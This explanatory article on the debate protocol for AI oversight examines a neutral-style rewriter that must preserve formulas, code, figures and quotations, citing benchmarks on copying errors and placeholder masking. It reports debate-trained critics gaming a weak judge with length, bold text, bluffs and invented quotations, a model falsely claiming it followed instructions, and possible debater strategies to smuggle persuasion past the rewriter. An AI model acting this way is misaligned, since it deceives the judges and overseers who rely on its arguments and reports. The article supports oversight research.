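# Keeping formulas, code, numbers and quotations intact when debate arguments are rewritten in a neutral style

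## Debate, neutral rewriting and the content that cannot be reworded

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to answer, or even to check, without help. In their version, both models state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains only what the other loses. The models train by playing many debates, with a reward for winning, and afterwards a user can ask for just the opening answer.

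Irving and his co-authors illustrate debate with a choice of holiday, in which one model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point alone but can weigh each once a model raises it. Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting.

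A debater is a model, or in some experiments a person, that argues for an assigned answer. The 2018 proposal instead lets the two sides choose what to defend, and they may choose the same answer. Many later experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to argue for something false.

The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and chooses an answer. The judge is deliberately weaker than the debaters because debate is meant for supervising systems that know or understand more than their supervisor. Experimenters imitate that gap in different ways. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid from the judge a story that both debaters could read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model argue both sides of claims about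 science and technology before people without expertise in them. These judges picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, brought no gain. When weaker language models judged the debates, a few became more accurate, most did not change significantly, and some became less accurate.

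A judge who cannot check everything will rely on other cues, and training rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge. Irving and his co-authors conceded at the start that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but they hoped debaters would come to convince judges by finding details the other side had missed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list among their key assumptions that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. If debaters can win with bold type or a confident tone, that assumption starts to fail, and they learn to use both.

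Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems both to write solutions and to criticise them, with a smaller fixed model as judge. Overall, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer with a critic than without one. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic turned to bold text, capitals, bluffs and made-up quotations, which easily swayed the judge. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

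Formatting alone can strongly affect which answer a judge prefers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models as evaluators. Human annotators preferred the version of an answer with markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

There is also fairly strong evidence that winning a debate and being right are linked to some degree. Khan and his co-authors found that judges became more accurate when debaters' arguments were selected for persuasiveness, measured as judge approval, but less accurate when a lone consultant's arguments were selected the same way. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that training debaters also made judges more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive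 when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debaters arguing over COVID-19 claims relied on evidence more than on other tactics. The narrower case for addressing style is that any share of a verdict that comes from emphasis, length or tone carries no information about the answer, and Kenton's results suggest that training can increase that share.

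### The rewriter and its two jobs

One proposed remedy is to have a trusted model, the rewriter, restate every argument before the judge reads it. The debaters write as before, but the rewriter puts both sides into the same house style, a fixed neutral manner of writing with, for example, no bold type, no insults, plain verbs and claims in a set order. The judge then cannot choose between the arguments by their style. *Judging the Judges* recommends a milder version, either normalising formatting before a model judges or telling the model to disregard it. Kenton and his co-authors instead limited each critique to up to 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but they point out that it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A rewriter might avoid that problem.

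Neutral rewriting achieves nothing unless it stops style from helping either side. It must also give the judge the same content that the debater wrote, with every claim at its original strength. A rewriter that changes the content or the strength of a claim becomes a third participant in the debate, and neither debater can respond to it.

No published debate experiment appears to have passed arguments through this kind of rewriter before the judge read them, so any estimate of how well it would work has to be inferred from other settings. The closest test of both demands is Priest's (2026) *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, in which models rewrote consumer complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different age, education, social status and place, and models then chose the remedy. The styles made small differences on average. In one arm, a model first rewrote every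 version in a single plain, polite, chronological style. With GPT-4o-mini choosing the remedy, that step cut the advantage of college-educated over high-school writing by 94%, and of high-status over low-status writing by 87%, while the facts still affected the decisions about as strongly as before.

That is encouraging on both counts, but the same rewriting reversed a small difference in a second system, Jev, which outputs probabilities over the possible remedies. Older and college-educated styles had done slightly better than others with Jev, but did slightly worse after standardisation. Word choice still revealed part of the original style. The decisions also did not become detectably more stable across versions of a complaint, perhaps, as Priest suggests, because a standardising rewrite is itself another paraphrase. At least one of two auditing models flagged changed facts in 6.5% of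 the standardised texts. A rewriter would probably have a harder time in a debate, because the debaters, unlike these complainants, would be trained models looking for whatever gets past it.

Even a perfect neutral rewrite would leave many of a judge's errors in place. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studied model judges marking students' mathematics and selected 72 solutions that the judge had marked badly wrong. After these were rewritten in a standard format that kept the underlying logic, the judge still failed seriously on 88.9% of them. Because the solutions were chosen for the judge's errors, the figure does not estimate how often style matters in general. It does suggest that tidier presentation gives little help to a judge that cannot follow the reasoning.

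### An invented argument

The two demands sit together well enough in ordinary prose. Many sentences express the same claim, and the rewriter can pick the plainest. In some parts of an argument that freedom runs out. Exact content means formulas, code, figures, citations and quotations, whose meaning depends on their precise form. Here is an invented argument, about an invented drug and an invented trial, that contains all five:

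> The evidence that this drug prevents infection is simply overwhelming. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009). That is a reduction of 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5. The analysis code leaves no room for doubt: `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question`. And a landmark trial confirms it: "Infections halved".

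The debater took the quotation from a longer sentence in the trial report, which the judge does not see: "Infections halved among patients who completed the course; we found no difference among all patients assigned to it."

A careless rewriter might turn the argument into this:

> The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, about 2% of untreated and 1% of treated patients became infected, which leaves a 0.9% chance that the drug does nothing. The reduction is 1 − 20/2000/40/2000 = 0.5. The analysis code is `significant = p_value > 0.05`. Previous studies state that "the number of infections fell by 50%".

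The tone is much better. Every one of the five items has suffered.

A formula's result depends on how its symbols are arranged. The rewriter dropped the brackets as clutter. Worked from left to right, the expression now comes to 0.999999875, but the line still gives the result as 0.5. A judge who checks it will conclude that the debater cannot do arithmetic, even though the debater's original formula was correct.

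Rewording code can change what it does when a computer runs it. With p = 0.009, the original comparison gives "true", but the reversed sign gives "false". The new variable name is harmless in this one line, but the program stops with an error if a later line still refers to `decisive_proof`. Deleting the comment after the hash sign did no harm, because the comment has no effect on what the program does.

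Damage to figures is easier to miss. The rewrite gives the right percentages, 2% and 1%, but leaves out the size of the groups. Two infections against one in groups of a hundred would give the same percentages but almost no evidence. The rewrite distorts the p-value more seriously. The p-value means that if the drug made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 0.9% of such trials. It is not the chance that the drug does nothing, which the argument doesn't give.

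A citation identifies a particular document that a reader can look up. "A landmark trial" is already vague, but it refers to a single trial. Rewriting it as "previous studies" loses that reference and makes one piece of evidence look like several.

Quotation marks mean that the exact words appear in the source. Suppose a debater quotes "Infections halved" from a trial report, and the rewriter changes the quotation to "The number of infections fell by 50%". The paraphrase is fair, but the report does not contain those words. Anyone who searches for them will find nothing and may suspect the debater of inventing the quotation. Kenton and his co-authors found that trained critics do invent quotations, so a sensible judge would hold this one against the debater, even though the rewriter changed it.

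The obvious response is to forbid the rewriter to change formulas, code, numbers and quotations. An exempted span is text that the rewriter may not change, and pass-through means delivering it to the judge exactly as the debater wrote it. Debate has needed some material of this kind from the beginning. Irving and his co-authors allowed for questions with more background material than a human could read, and let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, provided that a revealed piece "cannot be a lie". In their first experiment, the debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels that they chose to reveal and could not fake. A judge who receives only paraphrase has no comparable evidence to rely on.

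With all five items exempt, and only the prose around them in house style, the invented argument comes out like this:

> The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, 40 of 2,000 untreated and 20 of 2,000 treated patients became infected (p = 0.009). The reduction is 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5. The analysis code contains the line `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question`. The source is a landmark trial, whose report includes the words "Infections halved".

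Nothing is damaged now, but much of the salesmanship remains inside the protected text. The code tests whether one number is smaller than another, but its variable name and comment describe the matter as closed. The word "landmark" is praise. The formula reports a fall from 2% to 1% as 0.5, which sounds larger than one percentage point. The quotation is word for word, but it stops just before the words that would have hurt the debater's case. The digit experiment had the same gap, because a dishonest player who could not lie about a pixel could still choose which one to show. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and his co-authors attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show the blank space where the ink of an 8 should have been.

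Training would probably make this worse. If the rewriter removes a debater's adjectives, they no longer help it win, but a well-chosen variable name or a carefully trimmed quotation still does. Training would then reward the debater for putting its persuasion into the content that the rewriter must leave unchanged.

How far the two demands conflict depends on the item. Deleting the comment would not change the program's behaviour, and "landmark" could be deleted as long as the judge can still tell which trial the debater means. In those cases the persuasive wording is added to the exact content, and a careful system might remove it. But the debater also persuades by choosing to report 0.5 rather than one percentage point, and by choosing where to end the quotation. Rewording cannot remove the effect of those choices without changing what the debater said.

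## What language models change when they rewrite exact content

A language model instructed to leave a formula unchanged still has to generate it again, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one that scores highly. To reproduce "40 of 2,000" from a debater's argument in the judge's copy, it predicts "40", then "of", then "2,000". This usually works because the original text is part of the model's input and makes those tokens by far the most likely, but an exact match is not guaranteed because the model does not copy the string directly.

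Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open models to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific papers and code, and measured the gap between the scores of the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. The gap was wide for most correctly copied tokens, and errors were concentrated where it was narrow. Some errors were plausible wrong tokens in the middle of a passage, and in others the model kept writing after the passage should have ended. An add-on that slightly adjusted the scores in these close cases raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, without retraining the models.

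Small copying errors seem most likely where the true text differs from what its surroundings suggest. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tests an extreme version of this on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. The models had to copy 1,000-letter strings, made by repeating a short pattern of a's and b's and flipping some letters at random, and a single wrong letter counted as failure. Debaters won't submit strings like these, but a trial with 1,997 patients, where readers would expect 2,000, is a mild case of the same problem.

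Training can also discourage exact copying. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that instruction tuning rewards helpful, concise answers, which may bias a model towards summarising or restructuring. A model used for rewriting is probably more prone to this, since its task is to change the wording around the formula.

Language models can copy text with few changes. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026), models reproduced essays while adding tags to mark the parts of each argument. The average alteration rate was 0.23% for GPT-2 and 0.89% for OPT, both old models. It was 7.2% for Llama-3, mostly because of malformed tags and similar output errors rather than changed words. But these models had no instruction to reword anything.

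### Preservation by instruction alone

Doami, James and colleagues encountered this problem while trying to make old scientific papers readable for blind people, as they describe in *Use of LLMs in preparing accessible scientific papers* (2025). The papers were in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which an author can mark a line as a heading or simply make it large and bold. Screen readers can use marked headings but have trouble with lines that only look like headings. The team therefore asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to replace visual formatting with proper headings and similar labels.

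ChatGPT applied the rule for converting visual formatting too widely, changing the bold command inside formulas and breaking their syntax. Bold type can carry meaning in a formula. For example, a bold **v** usually stands for a vector. A house style that removes bold type can lead to the same mistake.

Adding instructions helped only partly. Telling ChatGPT to leave the body of each paper alone was "usually effective, but not reliably so". ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had followed the instructions when the file contained forbidden edits. When the team supplied an accessible paper as an example, ChatGPT copied that paper's author into the paper it was converting. In one trial, a single prompt converted 7 of 10 papers successfully. This was a three-day exploratory exercise with a 2024 model, so the success rate is weak evidence about current systems. The broken formulas are more informative,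 because the model produced them by applying a reasonable style rule where it did not belong.

Researchers often rely on an instruction alone to keep exact content intact. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase thousands of texts and told it to preserve every number, claim and qualification. They accepted any output that was successful and not empty. That may be enough for testing whether a paraphrase still reveals which model wrote the original text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses paraphrased mathematics problems that must keep their original answers. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep all numbers and LaTeX exactly, then compared the numbers automatically and repeated the request until they matched.

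A rewrite can keep every number and still change what the numbers mean, so matching numbers don't show that the content is intact. In the invented drug argument, a rewriter could keep both 40 and 20 but attach them to the wrong groups.

The closest available figure for a single rewrite into plain style is still 6.5%, the share of standardised complaints in which Priest's auditing models flagged changed facts. The figure's reliability depends partly on how well models detect such changes.

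### DELEGATE-52

The most detailed evidence on how models change the documents they edit comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark introduced in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026). It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files, music notation and Python code. The documents are real, and most are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

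A test of editing normally needs a correct edited version to compare against. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by using edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, they ask the model to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then ask it in a fresh session to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

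Each of the 19 models made ten such round trips per document, or 20 edits, cycling through five to ten tasks. The models also received related documents that they did not need for the task. A score of 100 means the model fully recovered the original.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
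| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about half. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching that score. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse in domains such as earnings statements and music notation.

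The Python result is encouraging for code in debates, but it comes from whole files of code, whereas a debater's argument embeds a line of code or a formula in prose. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, documents that were mostly ordinary prose degraded more than repetitive, highly structured ones, although the effects were small. Documents with a larger share of numbers did slightly better than average, so digits themselves do not seem especially prone to errors.

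Most of the damage came in sudden large losses, not the gradual decline that the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues count a drop of at least ten points in one round trip as a critical failure, and such failures account for at least 80% of each model's total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and GPT-5.4 in 13.9%. If rewriting arguments resembles these tasks, a debate judge would receive many clean rewrites and an occasional badly damaged one.

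The four GPT models that were given tools for reading files, writing files and running code all did worse than without them, by an average of six points after 20 edits. They often wrote out whole files, although a model that can run code could in principle change a few lines and leave the rest untouched. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and note that a better one might change the result.

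### Deleted content and wrong content

A lost figure and a wrong figure are different problems for a judge. To separate them, Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip. Coverage is the number after divided by the number before, capped at 1. Deletion is 1 minus coverage, and corruption is coverage minus the score, which runs from 0 to 1. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 0.7, coverage is 0.9, deletion is 0.1 and corruption is 0.2.

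By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a much smaller contrast, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. In both analyses, the stronger models tended to keep the content but get some of it wrong. These errors are harder to notice than deletions because a wrong number looks like a right one and doesn't shorten the text as a missing number does.

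Such errors are difficult enough to find that the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 domains. Each program first parses the document into structured data. A recipe, for example, becomes lists of ingredients with quantities and units, steps, and tips. The program then compares the two versions part by part, with ingredients and steps counting for 40% each and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not lower it.

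Laban and colleagues tested whether simpler, general-purpose methods could replace the parsers. They compared several methods' scores with the parsers' scores on 9,851 edited documents, using a rank correlation, on which 1 means that two methods put the documents in the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5.4, judging whether the two versions of a document meant the same, did best at 0.634. Much of that correlation came from easy cases such as empty or truncated outputs. Among documents that had kept roughly their original length, it fell to 0.474, which corresponds to about 22% of the variation in the parsers' scores. Methods that measure overlapping characters or words reached about 0.40.

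Character and word overlap penalised harmless changes, such as a reordered list. The model judge tended to be too generous, because a document with one seriously wrong number looks almost identical to the original. The auditing models in Priest's study may therefore have missed changes too, though they had the narrower task of finding altered facts in complaints rather than rating a whole document.

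The comparison treats the parsers' output as correct, but a parser misses whatever its designers left out. Laban and colleagues tested their parsers by removing parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion. A parser would also be too lenient for some exact content. It would accept 0.2 kg in place of 200 g, which is fine in a recipe but an error inside quotation marks.

DELEGATE-52 does not test restyling, because an instruction such as "improve the writing style" has no unique inverse. Most of its edits reorganise a document, which is probably harder than rewording it, and GPT-5.2 had the most trouble with tasks that required splitting, merging or classifying material. A rewriter would edit each argument once, so the scores after two edits are a better guide than those after 20. Arguments are also short, and in a test of document length, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two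 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000. However, a rewriter has to change nearly every sentence, while a model that sorts a ledger can leave each entry as it is.

The results also predate several OpenAI models released since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5 over the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the newer models may well do better. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on them.

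### Quotations

Quotations can be tested more strictly, because a program can search the source for the exact words. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 questions based on queries to a real veterinary service, and up to ten research articles per question. Each model had to support every claim with an excerpt from an article and give the excerpt's line numbers. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, about the length of a sentence.

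| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Also allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 85.5% |

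GPT-5.4's exact score is low mostly because it often left out words and marked the gap with dots. A program that allows for these ellipses matches 93% of its excerpts. Five of the six models fabricated less than 2% of their excerpts, but Mistral Small 4 made up all or part of more than 14% and paraphrased about 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the differences into formatting changes, paraphrases and fabrications. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 89% of a sample of 100, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

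A rewriter has an easier job than these models had, because the quotation is already in the argument and doesn't have to be found in a stack of articles. But even a faithful paraphrase is a failure if it appears in quotation marks, as with "Infections halved" in the invented argument. The stronger models paraphrased in roughly 1–3% of excerpts, even though the task called for excerpts from the source.

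### From one span to a whole argument

Small error rates add up quickly in an argument with a lot of exact content. If each span of exact content independently survives rewriting with probability *p*, all *n* spans survive with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 30, that is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so about one argument in four would reach the judge with at least one span altered. If each side submits one such argument, the chance that both stay intact is about 55%. For a single argument to stay intact 95% of the time, each span would have to survive with a probability of about 0.998.

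The same arithmetic applies within a span. To copy a 25-token quotation perfectly 99% of the time, a model can get each token wrong no more than about once in 2,500 attempts. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* gives this exponential effect as a reason models copy short stretches of data accurately but almost never produce a perfect copy beyond a certain length.

In Kartáč and colleagues' results, how often quotations survive depends heavily on how survival is defined. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact-match rate of 93.3%, ten quotations would all match only half the time. Ignoring differences in ellipses and formatting raises that chance to 84%.

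Assuming that spans break independently is convenient but probably wrong. The critical failures in DELEGATE-52 suggest that errors cluster, so that one rewrite goes badly wrong while many others are fine. If each of 30 spans survives 99% of the time on average, the share of arguments that survive whole could be anywhere from 70%, when no argument has more than one broken span, to 99%, when all the spans in an argument break together. Independence gives 74%, which is near the low end of that range. If errors cluster, fewer arguments would be damaged, but each damaged argument would have more broken spans.

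Either way, the damage would fall more heavily on the debater who relies on more exact content. At the same 99% rate and with independent errors, a debater who relies on three figures would have all of them preserved 97% of the time, compared with 74% for an opponent who relies on thirty. A rewriter could therefore put the better-documented side at a disadvantage even if it favoured neither debater's style. A more capable rewriter would narrow the gap, as would replacing each span with a placeholder token during rewriting so that the model never has to generate the span.

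## Replacing exact content with placeholders before rewriting

A placeholder is a short token that stands for an exempted span while the rewriter works on the prose around it. An ordinary program can insert the placeholders beforehand and restore the original text afterwards:

1. Find the spans of exact content in the debater's argument.
2. Store each span, character for character, in a table under its own placeholder.
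3. Replace each span in the argument with its placeholder.
4. Have the rewriter put the remaining prose into house style, with an instruction to keep every placeholder.
5. Check that every placeholder in the table occurs exactly once in the rewrite, and that the rewrite contains no others.
6. If the check succeeds, replace each placeholder with its stored text.
7. If it fails, ask for a new rewrite. After a fixed number of failures, deliver the debater's original wording.

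A debater could type "[N1]" into its argument to disrupt the restoration, so the program should choose placeholders that do not already occur there. It should also restore all the spans in a single pass. Otherwise, if a restored quotation contained "[N2]", the program might replace that text with a number.

The fallback in step 7 lets the debater's style through to the judge, so a debater that wins by style would gain from writing arguments that make the rewriter fail. Rewriting one sentence at a time limits how much style gets through, because only the failed sentence keeps its original wording. But the rewriter then can't put claims in a set order.

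For the invented drug argument, the program stores six spans:

| Placeholder | Stored text |
|---|---|
| [N1] | 40 of 2,000 |
| [N2] | 20 of 2,000 |
| [N3] | p = 0.009 |
| [F1] | 1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5 |
| [C1] | `decisive_proof = p_value < 0.05 # settles the question` |
| [Q1] | "Infections halved" |

The rewriter receives this:

> The evidence that this drug prevents infection is simply overwhelming. Among patients who completed the course, [N1] untreated and [N2] treated patients became infected ([N3]). That is a reduction of [F1]. The analysis code leaves no room for doubt: [C1]. And a landmark trial confirms it: [Q1].

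A good rewriter returns this:

> The argument is that the drug prevents infection. Among patients who completed the course, [N1] untreated and [N2] treated patients became infected ([N3]). The reduction is [F1]. The analysis code contains the line [C1]. The source is a landmark trial, whose report includes the words [Q1].

Each placeholder occurred once, so the check passed and the program restored all six spans exactly as the debater wrote them. The citation, "a landmark trial", had no placeholder because the program looks for author names and years. It survived only because the rewriter happened to leave it alone. If the rewriter had changed it to "previous studies", the check would still have passed.

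### Finding the spans

A program can find some exact content by its delimiters, such as the backticks around code, the dollar signs around a LaTeX formula or quotation marks. For numbers, it can use a regular expression, a pattern that describes the shape of text, such as digits with optional commas and a decimal point. The program should look for quotations, code and formulas first, so that it stores a number inside code, such as 0.05, as part of the code. Storing "40 of 2,000" as one span instead of two numbers also helps, because it leaves fewer pieces for the rewriter to misplace.

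Patterns match only the forms their writer anticipated. A pattern for digits misses "halved" and "one in fifty", and a formula written in words, such as "one minus the treated rate divided by the untreated rate", has no symbols to match. All of these stay in the prose, where the rewriter may turn "halved" into "fell sharply".

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, measured a similar problem in software that hides personal data from a language model and restores it in the model's answer. On synthetic documents, some of which had numbers written as words or unusual punctuation, regular expressions found about 91% of identifiers such as bank card and health service numbers, but no names, addresses or organisations. Loosely worded citations would probably be as hard to find as names.

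A program can also mask too much. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that masked usernames in its stored texts. Two common Romanian words got into the list of usernames, and the system masked them everywhere for eleven days before anyone noticed. If a program masked loaded words by mistake in a debate argument, the rewriter would not see them, and they would stay in the final text.

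A general language model does not reliably find the spans to replace. In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced private details in conversations with placeholders before a memory system stored them, then tested how well the system answered questions. One memory system, Mem0, scored 68.6% without masking, 67.9% when a specially trained model found the spans, and 32.2% when GPT-5.2 found them. The trained model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, and on a second dataset the score fell by only 0.7 points with the trained model and 5.1 points with GPT-5.2. Even so, how well the spans were found affected the scores in these tests far more than the use of placeholders did.

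A parser works out how the parts of a text nest, so it can find the end of a formula that contains nested brackets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *tmu* that LaTeX is difficult to parse because authors can define their own commands and a program cannot reliably recover the structure without running the document. They favour a format that stores a document as a tree, with each formula and citation as a separate node. A program could lock such a node without searching for it. However, debaters who submitted arguments in this format would be marking the locked spans themselves, which raises the question of who should be allowed to mark them.

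### Placeholders in document translation

Translating a scientific paper also requires changing the prose while keeping the formulas intact. *LaTeXTrans* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that translates the LaTeX source of whole papers from English into Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A parser merges the paper's files and replaces figure and table captions with placeholders. It then replaces whole environments, the marked blocks that hold most formulas, figures and tables. It replaces captions first because they sit inside those blocks but still need translating. Authors can define their own environments, so the system uses a language model to identify which environments contain text to translate.

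The remaining text still includes some LaTeX commands, and a translating model may drop or translate them. For example, it may turn `\left`, which adjusts the size of a bracket, into a backslash followed by the Chinese word for "left". A second model, the validator, checks each translated piece and returns faulty ones with an error report. Two more models maintain a running summary and a glossary.

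Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 papers, 50 in computer science, 30 in physics and 20 in mathematics. They counted how many translated papers LaTeX could turn into a PDF without manual repair, and how many formatting errors each paper contained.

| | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that compiled | 97% | 85% | 90% |
| Errors per paper | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Errors per mathematics paper | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.35 |

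Neither measure shows whether the formulas were correct, because a formula with a plus in place of a minus still compiles. The error count also understates the damage, since one broken command that spoils many cross-references counts as one error. Human raters judged the format of Chinese translations of mathematics and computer science papers, and found no format errors in 59 of 67 papers from LaTeXTrans, against 49 of 69 from gpt-academic, an existing tool. But they found severe corruption in 3 of LaTeXTrans's 20 mathematics papers, so a system built around placeholders can still fail badly in papers with many formulas.

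Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation, starting with plain translation by a language model and adding one component at a time. With GPT-4o as translator, adding the parser raised an automatic score of translation quality from 67.2 to 74.5, and adding the validator raised it by only another 0.1. Results with DeepSeek-V3 were similar. This suggests that taking formulas out does not harm the translation of the prose and may improve it, which is encouraging for neutral rewriting. However, the ablation measured only translation quality, not how many formulas the placeholders kept intact.

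*PDFMathTranslate* (Ouyang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to finished PDF pages, which have no LaTeX markup to parse. The program detects the layout of each page with an image-recognition model, sends only the text to a translation service, and redraws the page with the translated text in place. It had more than 222,000 downloads by June 2025. Ouyang and colleagues show two successful examples but do not measure how often formulas survive, and they note that results depend on how accurately the model detects the layout.

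The translation industry has long used markup for the same purpose. A web author can mark a product name or a piece of code with the attribute `translate="no"`, and translation software that respects the attribute leaves the text alone. XLIFF, a standard file format for exchanging text between translation tools, represents formatting codes as inline tags that the translator moves as units. Version 2 can also specify whether a translator may copy, delete or reorder a tag. A debate system could set similar rules for its placeholders.

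### How much the rewriter can see

A placeholder can hide a span completely, reveal what type of thing it is, or leave it visible but locked:

| Design | What the rewriter reads |
|---|---|
| Opaque | The reduction is [X4]. |
| Typed | The reduction is [FORMULA 1]. |
| Visible but locked | The reduction is `<keep 4>1 − (20/2000)/(40/2000) = 0.5</keep>`. |

The rewriter cannot read what an opaque placeholder stands for, so it cannot choose between "patient" and "patients" after a hidden number, or tell whether a hidden quotation is a full sentence or a fragment. It also cannot judge whether the surrounding words are fair. If a debater writes "a dramatic reduction of [X4]", the rewriter can delete "dramatic", but it cannot tell that the formula gives a relative reduction, so it cannot state that in the prose. If the debater repeats a p-value three times for emphasis, the rewriter gets three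 different placeholders and has to keep them all.

A typed placeholder such as "percentage 1" solves part of the grammar problem. Chen and colleagues compared typed and untyped placeholders in three memory systems on two datasets. Typed placeholders lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and untyped ones by 2.7 to 8.7. Replacing private details with asterisks and never restoring them lowered it by 8 to 42 points. These systems answered questions from memory rather than rewriting text, but both tasks require a model to understand a sentence with a piece missing.

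In the visible design, the rewriter can read everything. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) uses a related notation to prepare mathematics problems in several languages. It prompts a model to label the names and digits in a translated problem, writing each label beside the value in a form such as `{num_digit, 40}`, without changing any of the words. This relies on the model to copy the values correctly, whereas a debate system can discard whatever the rewriter puts between the tags and insert the stored text.

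Letting the rewriter see the protected content also has risks. A quotation might contain instructions aimed at the rewriter, which an opaque placeholder would hide. A rewriter that can see "40 of 2,000" might also write "2%" elsewhere, where no placeholder protects the figure. Typed placeholders seem like a reasonable default for numbers, but formulas and quotations probably need to be visible because the wording around them depends on their content.

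### Lost, altered and invented placeholders

Masking works only if the placeholders survive the rewrite. Beskorovainyi gave two small open models documents with placeholders such as [PERSON_1] and asked them to write a summary and a reply letter. Across 760 answers in UK English, the program that replaced the placeholders with the original text failed to restore the right text for only one. The models had altered 65 placeholders, for example by dropping a bracket, but the program recognised all of them. The models also invented 21 placeholders that matched no original text.

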